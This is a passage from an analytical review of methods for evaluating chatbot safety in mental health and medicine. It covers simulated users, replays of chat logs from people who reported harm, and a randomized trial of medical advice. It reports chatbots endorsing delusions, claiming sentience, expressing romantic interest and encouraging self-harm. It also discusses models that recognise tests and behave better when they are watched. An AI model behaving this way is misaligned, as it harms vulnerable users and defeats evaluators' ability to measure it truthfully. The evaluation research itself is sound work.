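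The simulated users got lower marks than the judge. Clinicians gave the users' overall presentation a median realism score of 4 out of 5, but their communication only 3. The mean score for communication was 3.2 when Gemini 3 played the user and 2.5 when Claude Opus 4.1 did. Some raters said the users repeated themselves. This may make the test easier, since a chatbot that misses a warning sign gets another chance when the user repeats it. The developers have since given the simulated users a memory of what they said earlier, which seems to help.

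Disclosure was a bigger problem, because the simulated users did not reliably follow their instructions about how much to reveal. The level of disclosure that clinicians saw in a transcript matched the instructed level in only 36.5% of ratings. With three levels, about a third would match by chance if the instructions used each level equally often and had no effect. The errors went in both directions, with 58 ratings above the instructed level and 55 below it, so the simulated users were not consistently too open.

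When simulated users don't follow their instructions, this undermines any result that depends on sorting users by those instructions. Suppose a chatbot misses 2% of explicit disclosures and 20% of indirect ones. If half of the users instructed to be indirect state the problem outright, the measured miss rate for indirect disclosures will be 11%. Reweighting the results to match the mix in real use would keep this error. Evaluators could avoid it by sorting conversations by what the user actually wrote, but they would then need to check that enough indirect conversations remained.

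Another evaluation, SIM-VAIL, was rated more realistic. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model plays users who each have one of five psychological vulnerabilities, such as psychosis or insecure attachment, and one of six aims, such as getting the chatbot to confirm a belief or play down symptoms. The model played each of the 30 resulting profiles in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of at most ten turns.

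Twenty-seven clinicians rated SIM-VAIL's simulated exchanges 4.15 out of 5 for realism on average, and called only 1% of them clearly artificial. SIM-VAIL's simulated users may have been more realistic than those in *VERA-MH*, but Bentley's clinicians judged whole conversations, while SIM-VAIL's rated individual turns, where repetition is harder to notice. One of SIM-VAIL's senior authors works at Microsoft AI, which paid for the clinicians' ratings. Microsoft's Copilot was not among the nine chatbots tested.

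### A simulator built from patient chats

Clinicians who rate the realism of a transcript have to compare it with their idea of how people talk to chatbots. Comparing simulated conversations with real ones is more direct. *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence* (Matos, Buege and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,053 real conversations between patients and a health chatbot and found that the patients differed widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion. But most simulated patients are cooperative and articulate.

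One simulator represents a patient as a combination of clinical content, emotional state, conversational strategy and communication style. Fifteen people tried to tell simulated conversations from real ones and were right 55% of the time. Guessing would give 50% if the two kinds were equally common.

Modelling the components separately lets researchers keep the illness constant while changing how the patient talks about it. Matos and colleagues used five types of patient to test how well four language models judged urgency, with clinicians grading 1,164 cases. They found that communication style could significantly change the triage result. Researchers can't detect this weakness with a vignette written in a clinician's neutral prose, because it tests only one style, and possibly one that few patients use.

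Like the vignettes in *K-Bench*, this design can break the natural correlations between features, for example by producing a breathless patient who writes long, relaxed paragraphs. Such patients help show what affects a model, but they should not count towards an estimate of its overall accuracy.

### Why passing as human is not enough

An accuracy of 55% sounds close to proof that the simulator behaves like a patient. It shows much less than that. Suppose graders see equal numbers of real and simulated conversations. Let D be the total variation distance between the two groups, which is the largest difference in how often any given set of conversations occurs in each. D is 0 if the groups are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The best possible accuracy is

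½ + D/2

If graders are right 55% of the time, D is at least 0.10, ignoring sampling error. It could be larger, because the graders may have missed differences that a better grader would use.

A simulator can have a very small D and still greatly understate a chatbot's failure rate. Suppose 5% of real users hint at danger and drop the subject when the chatbot fails to respond. A simulator never does this but is otherwise perfect, so D is 0.05, and even an ideal grader would correctly identify conversations as real or simulated only 52.5% of the time. If the chatbot fails in 40% of conversations with these users and 1% of the rest, its failure rate is 2.95% with real users but 1% with the simulator, an understatement by a factor of about three.

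To find out whether a simulator predicts results with real users, researchers have to run the same test with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this for customer service in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles airline bookings and shop orders while a language model plays the customer. They had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same agent.

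GPT-4o, one of the simulators, differed from people in several ways:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tended to provide names, email addresses and order numbers at once, where a person might only say that they needed help with a return. People told the agent it was being ridiculous, while simulators politely tried something else. Zhou and colleagues call the result an "easy mode". The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

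Readers can also use the study to check whether a simulator that sounds more human predicts results better. Zhou and colleagues scored each simulator's style from 0 to 100 for similarity to people. They also sorted the tasks into five difficulty levels, measured how far the agent's success rate with the simulator differed from its rate with people at each level, and averaged the differences.

GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for human-like style, but its success rates were off by just 9.6 percentage points, close to the 8.1-point difference between two groups of people. GPT-5.1 sounded more human, at 47.3, but was off by 17.2 points. Across the twelve general-purpose simulators in the paper's main comparison, the correlation between style and error works out at about −0.14. A strong negative correlation would mean that simulators with a more human style made more accurate predictions. Twelve models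 are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but these results give no reason to infer accuracy from style.

Attempts to make simulators more human have had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to correct the differences they had found. On a sample of 50 tasks, some features moved closer to human behaviour, but the error in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human conversation also did poorly. One sometimes slipped out of the user role and introduced itself as a customer service agent.

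Simulated users can make a test easier or harder than real users would. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. The simulations overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Changing the model that played the customer shifted the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. The simulators matched speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English least closely, so an average error can hide larger errors for some groups.

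Lack of variety may be the hardest fault to see in a transcript, because each conversation can be plausible even if the set is too uniform. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares 24 simulators with the full range of real users' behaviour in coding and writing tasks. It reports a large gap, with the simulators missing some human behaviours and showing some that real users don't. It also begins to explore combining simulators with complementary behaviour as a remedy.

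None of these three studies concerns health, and Zhou and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to clinical conversations. Their human participants were also playing a role, and someone pretending to want a refund may be more patient than someone who has lost the money. There is some evidence from medicine, though, where simulated patients failed to predict how well people did in a randomized study of the public using chatbots for medical decisions.

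Zhou and colleagues recommend improving a simulator with one set of human conversations and evaluating it with another. Otherwise, a good match may show only that the developers adjusted the simulator to fit those conversations. Transluce's evaluation may have this weakness because it used anonymised data from OpenAI and Anthropic both to improve its simulated users and to validate them. Human labelling and automated checks provided some additional evidence. A stronger test would be to predict how often a behaviour occurs in one company's real traffic before looking at that company's data.

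### Comparing models with the same users

Comparisons between chatbots can survive faults that make each chatbot's failure rate wrong. Let e be the error that a simulator adds to a chatbot's failure rate. For chatbots A and B, which talk to the same simulated users,

measured difference = true difference + (e for A − e for B)

If simulated users disclose too readily and this lowers the failure rates of models A and B by five points each, the difference between the models stays the same. But if A is good at drawing out reluctant users and B is not, simulated users who volunteer everything will help B more. The test then understates A's advantage in the cases where it would benefit real people most.

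Transluce's comparison of old and new models is fairly safe from this problem because the gap is so large. Even the worst of the newest models was 33 points below the best of the three older ones that Transluce names. The simulator could account for that gap only if it distorted the results for old and new models very differently. This could happen if newer models recognised simulated users and behaved better with them. In SIM-VAIL, Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which the chatbot recognised an audit, but a model might recognise one without its text showing it. A difference of a few points between two recent models needs more support, ideally from several simulators and judges.

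In SIM-VAIL, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for concerning behaviour, 1.02 on a scale from 1 to 10, but the same model also played the users, and Anthropic models served as judges. To check whether this had favoured Claude, SIM-VAIL repeated Claude's test with GPT-5 in both roles, and its score rose to 1.9. This was still below the next-best chatbot's 3.02, which SIM-VAIL took as proof that using related models had not caused Claude's lead. However, the 3.02 comes from the original test. A fair comparison would have needed GPT-5 to test the other chatbots as well, since it may play users or score replies differently from the Anthropic models.

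Simulation also allows experiments that would be impossible with real users. SIM-VAIL replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one and let the conversation continue. For at least the next five turns, the chatbot's replies were less concerning than those in a copy of the conversation without the change. The experiment shows that these chatbots were sensitive to what they had already written and that an early correction could help, although a real person might have responded to the safer reply differently from the simulated user.

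SIM-VAIL's failure rates do not show how often chatbots fail in ordinary use, because the study gave each of its 30 profiles equal weight and instructed the simulated users to steer the chatbot towards a failure. The University of Oxford's announcement of the study warns against using the results to estimate how often concerning interactions ordinarily occur. The paper describes its findings less carefully, as a "clinically meaningful risk floor". The 30 profiles do leave out many kinds of risk, but "floor" suggests a minimum rate, and people who are not trying to provoke a failure may well encounter fewer of them than the test found.

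Multiplying a simulated failure rate by a base rate does not reliably estimate how many real users are affected. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, or roughly 560,000 of about 800 million people. If a model reinforced delusions in 10% of simulated conversations, multiplying would give 56,000 people a week. This calculation assumes that the simulated users represent those 560,000 people, although Transluce deliberately included many difficult cases. It also assumes that each person has one conversation a week. There is no way to tell from the simulation whether the estimate is too high or too low.

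Zhou and colleagues suggest testing many systems with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the systems rank in the same order. This would work for many everyday health questions but is much harder for suicide risk or psychosis, where researchers cannot ethically ask people in crisis to try out several chatbots. The closest substitute is a conversation that someone in crisis has already had.

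## Tests that replay the chat logs of people who reported harm

Some people who were harmed while using a chatbot have given researchers their chat logs. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm from a chatbot. A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user's false beliefs and the chatbot's replies reinforce each other. Some users became convinced that the chatbot was conscious, others became convinced that they had discovered new physics, and one died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

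The team recruited volunteers through a survey between September 2025 and January 2026 and received more logs from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally. It left out logs that were not in English, were difficult to process or showed no evidence of delusions. All 19 remaining logs therefore contain delusional thinking, so researchers can use them to study what such conversations look like but not to estimate how common they are.

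The researchers wrote 28 codes, each a label for something a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as expressing loneliness or claiming to be sentient. Gemini 3 Flash scored how well each code fitted every message, from 0 to 10, with the three previous messages as context. A score of 7 or more counted as a match for most codes, but the cutoff was 9 for codes about harm and a few others.

On average across participants, 15.5% of a user's messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbot endorsed a delusion in 29.4% of its messages, presented itself as sentient in 21.2%, and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. Averaging across participants matters because one person supplied 31% of all the messages.

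The software flagged 81 user messages as expressing suicidal thoughts, and two researchers confirmed 69 of them. In 56.4% of these cases the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help, and in 9.9% it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. The second figure is uncertain because, in a validation sample, human annotators confirmed only three of the ten messages the software labelled as facilitating self-harm.

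Some conversations in the logs are also far longer than those in most tests. The median conversation had 14 messages, but the mean was 82 and the longest had 5,067. Conversations continued for more than twice as long, on average, after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages at the same relative point. This is a correlation, and people who feel attached to a chatbot may talk to it more anyway.

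### How DelusionEval turns a log into a test

In August 2026, largely the same team published a test that gives these conversations to other models. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, cut the logs into overlapping windows of up to 20 messages. They looked for windows in which the original chatbot had shown one of 16 behaviours:

- five kinds of sycophancy, such as exaggerated praise;
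- four delusional behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient;
- three that build a relationship, such as expressing romantic interest;
- two that facilitate self-harm or violence;
- two that discourage self-harm or violence.

Software ranked the windows by how often the behaviour occurred. A language model then prioritised windows that were coherent, showed the behaviour clearly and made sense without the earlier conversation. Eight researchers read the candidates and kept up to 50 per behaviour. The final set has 589 different histories from 18 of the participants, or 677 if histories used for more than one behaviour are counted once for each.

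A window might begin with a user message U₁, the original chatbot's answer A₁ and a second user message U₂. The new model first receives only U₁ and writes a reply. For the next item, the test discards that reply and gives the model U₁, A₁ and U₂. This continues until the model has answered every user message in the window.

GPT-5.1 acts as the judge and scores each reply from 0 to 10 for the behaviour in question. Let s be 1 if the score reaches the cutoff for that behaviour and 0 otherwise, and let U be the number of replies scored in a window. The model's result for the behaviour is

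S = Σ s / Σ U

where the first sum runs over all replies in all windows and the second over all windows.

For example, the cutoff for endorsing a delusion is 7. Suppose a window has ten user messages, and the judge scores the ten replies 2, 0, 7, 8, 3, 6, 9, 1, 7 and 4. Four of them reach the cutoff, so the window's rate is 40%. The reply that scored 6 doesn't count, and a reply that scores 9 counts the same as one that scores 7. Replies are pooled across windows, so longer windows carry more weight. If a second window has five replies and one reaches the cutoff, the combined rate is 5 out of 15, or 33.3%.

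### Results by model family

The table shows three of the 16 behaviours for some of the models. A high percentage is bad in the first two columns and good in the third.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 10.7% | 52.3% |
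| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61.9% | 51.2% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, high reasoning | 19.8% | 26.2% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 5.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 71.9% | 37.4% |
| Original transcripts | 85.4% | 90.8% | 28.0% |

GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed a delusion, but it expressed romantic interest in a fifth of its replies to the relevant chat excerpts. Qwen3.5-9B had low rates of harmful behaviour but also rarely discouraged self-harm, so a model can avoid the worst replies without helping much.

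Newer and larger models were not consistently better. The rate across the four delusional behaviours rose from 32.3% for GPT-4 Turbo to 50.3% for GPT-4o, then fell to 15.6% for GPT-5.4. In one chat excerpt, a user reminded the chatbot of a promise to make it feel things. GPT-5.4 Mini replied that it has no feelings in the human sense, while the larger GPT-5.4 told the user they had succeeded in making it feel.

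Extra reasoning before the reply made little difference. The larger Qwen model, whose reasoning is visible, often justified a harmful reply by treating the conversation as fiction or role play. But the people who wrote these messages had reported real delusions. One participant in the chat log study started with fiction and came to believe that a character was sentient.

The self-harm column scores a reply to every user message in a window, including messages that have nothing to do with self-harm. The original transcripts score only 28.0%, although the researchers chose those windows because the chatbot had discouraged self-harm in them. GPT-5.4's score of 70.0% therefore doesn't mean that it ignored three in ten people who disclosed suicidal thoughts.

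### What a longer history changes

A 20-message window is a small part of a conversation that runs to hundreds of messages. In a separate experiment, Moore and colleagues added earlier messages from the original conversation before each window. With 350 added, the rate at which GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

One explanation is that the model imitates the chat history, so if the chatbot has already endorsed a delusion fifty times, the model is likely to endorse it again. But in a regression that controlled for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour, each additional 100 messages was still associated with about 4 points more delusional behaviour, 6 points more relationship-building and 4 points less discouragement of harm. Sycophancy and the facilitation of harm showed no clear change. Conversation length therefore seems to matter in itself,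 at least for this model.

The 11-point rise may also have another cause. The first figure covers all the windows, while the second includes only those with 350 earlier messages available. People deep into a conversation may write messages that are harder to answer well, whatever history the model sees. Using the same windows at every history length would remove this difference. The paper does this for delusional behaviour and for discouraging violence, but not for self-harm. The windows for discouraging self-harm also come from only six people.

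If the effect holds, tests with short histories will understate how often a model fails the users who talk to it longest. Reweighting cannot correct this if the test contains no long conversations.

### The user who cannot react

The new model's replies cannot change the course of the conversation. Suppose it answers a declaration of love by explaining that it is a program. A live user might argue, feel hurt or leave, but the next item in the replay contains the original chatbot's reply, which returned the user's love, and the user's grateful answer. The new model has to continue as if it had written that reply.

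Replaying old chat logs can make a new model look worse than it would be in use, because the logs contain the old model's replies. Suppose the new model fails in 40% of replies when the chatbot has already gone along with a delusion and in 10% otherwise. If the old model went along in 80% of the logs, the replay gives a failure rate of 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%. If the new model would go along in only 20% of its own conversations, its failure rate in use would be 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%. In SIM-VAIL, the test with simulated users, a single safer reply made the next five or more replies less concerning, which supports the idea that early replies matter.

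Replaying old transcripts can also understate the risk of a new model. If the new model contradicts a user, the user may push back repeatedly, and the model may eventually give in. The old transcript contains no such pressure if the old model agreed at once.

*Protecting the Wellbeing of Our Users* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a test that deliberately has a new Claude model continue real conversations it didn't start, to see whether it can correct a conversation that has already gone wrong. The conversations concerned mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm, and users had shared them through Anthropic's feedback button. In later work on personal guidance, Anthropic did the same with conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. The company notes that the test is harder because Claude tries to stay consistent with what it has apparently said before. This is a sensible stress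 test, but its failure rate doesn't show how often the new model would fail in conversations it had handled from the start.

Replay does closely match one real situation. When a company replaces a model, people may reopen an old chat and continue it with the new model, with the old model's replies still in the conversation. A replay measures the new model's first reply in such a chat.

Keeping the user's messages fixed may matter little for ordinary traffic. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI found that simulating several turns instead of one did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. That result is weak reassurance for delusional spirals, because most ordinary chats are short, and in a spiral the problem under study is how the user and chatbot influence each other.

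### Why GPT-4o did better the second time

GPT-4o generated about 64% of the chatbot messages in the selected windows of the chat logs. When Moore and colleagues reran it on the same windows, 50.3% of its replies showed delusional behaviours, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts.

Selection alone would produce much of this drop, even if the model had not changed. A language model's output is partly random, so the same message can get a good reply one day and a bad one the next. Suppose a model replies badly 90% of the time to each of 500 messages, and 30% of the time to each of another 500. A researcher who keeps only the messages that got a bad reply will have about 450 from the first group and 150 from the second. All 600 original replies were bad, but if the same model answers these messages again, it will fail on about 405 + 45 = 450 of them, or 75%.

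The original system may also have differed from the one in the test. Moore and colleagues mention system prompts, memory of earlier chats and different versions of GPT-4o, none of which the replay reproduces. They conclude that the test may underestimate harmful behaviour in some real chatbots. Their design cannot show how much of the gap comes from selection and how much from the system. Running GPT-4o again on randomly chosen windows from the same logs would help, because selection could not cause a gap there.

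The choice of baseline affects how much progress the results show. GPT-5.4 reduced delusional behaviour by 70.6 points compared with the original transcripts, and by 34.7 points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 41.6) compared with GPT-4o under the same test conditions. The second comparison is much fairer, but it still puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage because the windows mostly come from conversations in which GPT-4o went wrong. Messages that only GPT-5.4 would handle badly had little chance of being selected.

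OpenAI's self-harm figures show how large this kind of distortion can be. On prompts that OpenAI selected because earlier models had failed on them, the self-harm failure rate fell by 72%, from 4.7% for GPT-5.2 to 1.3% for GPT-5.4. In live ChatGPT traffic, undesired self-harm content fell by roughly a quarter, from about 5 to 3.7 per 100,000 replies.

### The judge, the participants and access to the data

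*DelusionEval* cites moderate agreement between the LLM judge and human annotators, with a kappa of 0.566. That figure is for Gemini 3 Flash, which did the labelling in the earlier chat log study. *DelusionEval* itself uses GPT-5.1 as the judge, which reached a kappa of 0.509 on the 16 chatbot behaviours. GPT-5.1's raw agreement with the human majority was slightly higher than Gemini's, at 79.8% against 77.9%.

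The two studies also use different cutoffs for the harm codes, 9 in the first and 5 in the second. A lower cutoff catches more real cases but also more false positives, so the rates of harmful replies in the two papers are not comparable. Judge errors matter most where the behaviour is rare. A difference between 0% and 3% in facilitating self-harm could come largely from borderline messages, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o in endorsing delusions is too large to explain that way.

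Each participant contributed between 3 and 99 windows. Moore and colleagues repeated their main comparisons 18 times, leaving out a different person each time, and no comparison changed direction, so no single participant determined the direction of those results. But all 18 people had reported harm and agreed to share their chats, and the windows about violence come from only four of them. The results may not apply to someone whose delusions take another form.

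Outsiders cannot check the finding about long histories because the team will not release the extended conversations. Removing every identifying detail from hundreds of messages about someone's life is not feasible. The paper is inconsistent about whether the 20-message windows are available. It gives a location for the data and mentions a data use agreement, but elsewhere states that the team releases only the code. Public collections are a poor substitute for these logs. In the WildChat sample that Sheahan and Carroll replayed, about 67% of conversations had at most two user messages.

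### Models that recognise a test

A model is also less likely to recognise a test if the text is real rather than invented. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use evaluation awareness. It threatens validity if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Suppose a chatbot fails in 2% of the conversations it takes for tests and in 10% of the rest. If it recognises 99% of test conversations and mistakes 5% of real ones for tests, it will fail about 2.1% of the time in testing and 9.6% in real use.

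By 2024, researchers were using short text excerpts to measure how well language models could tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes a dedicated benchmark from 2025 that measured this ability in nine leading models, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The benchmark reported AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The best results were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

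Later, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also showed that a simple classifier trained on models' internal activity could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models still gave a 15–55% probability that they were being tested after being told they were talking to real users.

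Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of traditional tests, real ChatGPT conversations and replays of real conversations, and asked whether each came from real use or a test. The model labelled 98.9–100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of the replayed ones. It relied largely on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions. The traditional tests covered coding, mathematics, question answering and misbehaviour such as scheming, but not mental health, so the model may be less reliable at recognising a well-written message from a simulated person in distress as a test.

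A model that can recognise a test may not think about it unprompted, or act on the thought. Williams and colleagues found explicit reasoning about being tested in 1.2–26.8% of transcripts from tests of misbehaviour, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. In a March 2026 post, OpenAI states that this awareness has already influenced the results of some tests. There is less evidence about whether it changes how a model responds to someone who is suicidal. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how a developer can compare stated awareness in its tests with that in live traffic, but cautions that a model may be aware without saying so.

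A chatbot's suspicion that it is being tested does not always make the test less valid. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by an artificial environment. If a dramatic message makes a chatbot suspect a test, the same message from a real user may do so too, and the test then reproduces a real effect. Suspicion caused by a clumsy persona or an exam-style instruction has no such counterpart in real use.

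*DelusionEval* uses real messages, but models may still recognise it as a test. To protect participants, software replaced names with invented ones, sometimes adding professional titles. In one example, a user looks forward to "a Angela Crane cruise", apparently because the software mistook a cruise company's name for a person's. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that such oddities could reveal the test. They don't report how often the models recognised it, which they could check by asking the models to classify the windows as test or real use.

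### Replaying a random sample

Instead of selecting harmful conversations, evaluators can replay a random sample, as OpenAI does before releasing a model. The resulting forecasts were good on average across 20 behaviours but weaker for the three closest to mental health. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4.

| Undesired content | Forecast from replay | Actual rate | Previous model's rate |
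|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| Mental health | 3.1 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 12.6 |

In all three areas, assuming that nothing would change gave a closer estimate than the replay. The largest error was for emotional reliance, which the replay understated by a factor of three. One possible reason is that the replay reused messages people had written to the previous model. If GPT-5.4 encouraged attachment, people may have responded with messages that invited more of it, and the replay would not include those. Williams and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the error may instead come from an imperfect copy of the live product.

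## A randomized study of the public using chatbots for medical decisions

A replay test cannot show what a person does with a chatbot's advice, because nobody receives it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had 1,298 adults in the UK make medical decisions with or without a chatbot. Bean also led *Measuring what Matters*, the review of 445 benchmarks.

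On their own, the three language models in the study named a relevant medical condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, less often than people who used a search engine or any other source they liked. The models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about as often as the people who used other sources.

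### Ten cases and four groups

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. They revised each scenario until they agreed on the right level of care: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider. The researchers accepted any condition on any of the four lists.

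The scenarios address the participant as the patient ("You have a persistent headache"). They give the symptoms, some details of the patient's life and a medical history. Some of this information is irrelevant, so participants have to work out what matters.

The researchers recruited people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. Chatbot users did not know which model they were using and had to send it at least one message. The control group could use any method they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually that of the National Health Service (NHS). Most participants completed two scenarios, and each group produced 600 answers.

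Every participant chose a level of care and then listed all the conditions they considered relevant to that choice. The list counted as correct if it contained at least one accepted condition, whatever else was on it.

### Worse at naming the condition, no better at choosing care

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
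| Model mentions a relevant condition in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names a relevant condition | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | below 44.2% | below 44.2% | below 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. If chatbot users were right at most 34.5% of the time, the control group was right at most about 48% of the time. The abstract understates this difference by describing chatbot users as no better than the control group on either measure.

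None of the three chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group in how often they chose the right level of care. Across all four groups, 43% of answers were right, compared with 20% expected from guessing. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. With 600 answers per group, the study could easily have missed a true difference of five percentage points in either direction. It is therefore good evidence against a large benefit from these chatbots, but not against a small one.

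The level of care is also the more important result for a patient's health. Someone with a brain haemorrhage who goes to hospital will get treatment even if they thought they had a migraine.

In a summary on their research group's website, Bean and colleagues say that "chatbots still make terrible doctors" and that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. The results for naming conditions support searching online, but the results for choosing a level of care do not. The study also cannot show how well people do with their judgement alone, because the control group chose their own sources.

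### Why one gap is five times the other

The gap between a model alone and a person using it was at least 60 points for naming conditions and about 12 points for choosing the level of care.

Part of the difference may come from the scoring, which counts a list of conditions as correct if it contains a single match. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, but a model that tries to name every relevant condition may list many more. If each listed condition independently had a 34% chance of being an accepted one, a list of one would be correct 34% of the time and a list of five 87% of the time, even though the longer list reflects no better medical judgement.

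The question about the level of care avoids this problem because people and models both choose one of five answers. Its 12-point gap is therefore a fairer estimate of how much accuracy is lost when a person consults the model about a case, compared with giving the model the case directly. For Llama 3, even this gap could be due to chance.

List length is less likely to explain why the chatbot users did worse than the control group, because people in both groups answered the same question in the same form.

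### What users left out

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of conversations, compared with 91–99% of cases when they received the whole scenario. To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked.

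One participant with the gallstones scenario did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. All three facts could have pointed to gallstones.

A sample of 30 gives only a rough estimate of the share of incomplete first messages, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 70%. First messages in ordinary use could easily be less complete, because these participants had read an account of their symptoms, whereas a person at home has to notice the symptoms and find words for them.

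Some users asked closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which narrowed what the model was likely to discuss. Another user deliberately withheld information and later used it to check the model's suggestions. This is a sensible way to test an adviser, but it makes the first answer worse.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones after the user supplied more details. In two others, it focused on a single term that had little to do with the case ("pre-eclampsia" and "Saudi Arabia"). In one conversation, a model recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number. Users could sometimes recover from a model's errors. In a case of renal colic, the pain caused by a kidney stone, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms at first, but the participant steered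 the conversation back and reached the right conclusion.

### Two headaches, opposite advice

Two participants with the brain haemorrhage scenario sent GPT-4o very similar messages describing a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, while the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistency, but only one participant mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. Sudden onset is a classic sign of this kind of bleed, so that detail may explain why GPT-4o recognised the danger in one conversation and missed it in the other. Random variation could also explain the difference. Sending each message to the model 50 times would help to separate the two explanations.

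The advice to lie down was wrong under either explanation. A severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light is alarming even if it did not start suddenly, and a doctor who did not know how it began would ask.

Doctors take a patient's history to fill in such missing facts. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history matched the final diagnosis. The paper uses "preformulation gap" to mean the difference between a patient's own account and a case ready for diagnosis, and it tests whether models ask the key questions before giving advice.

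### What users did with the suggestions

Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their answer. GPT-4o mentioned one in 65.7% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of its users' answers included one. Therefore, in at least 47% of the conversations where GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition, the participant's answer did not include one.

Participants had little basis for choosing among the conditions the models suggested. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' lists. Of the conditions participants wrote down, 38.7% were on the lists, so people chose only slightly better than if they had picked suggestions at random.

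A simple calculation shows how much this step matters. Let m be the share of conversations in which the model mentions a relevant condition, and k the share of those in which the participant writes one down. If participants never name a relevant condition that the model did not mention, their overall success rate is

m × k

Averaged over the three models, m is about 69%, so a success rate of 34.5% implies a k of about 50%. If users told the models everything and m rose to 95%, but k stayed at 50%, users would succeed about 48% of the time, no better than the control group. If m stayed at 69% but users recognised 90% of the correct suggestions, they would succeed about 62% of the time. The calculation is crude, since a model with better information might also make a clearer recommendation. Still, a chatbot that only got better at asking questions would fix less than half of the problem.

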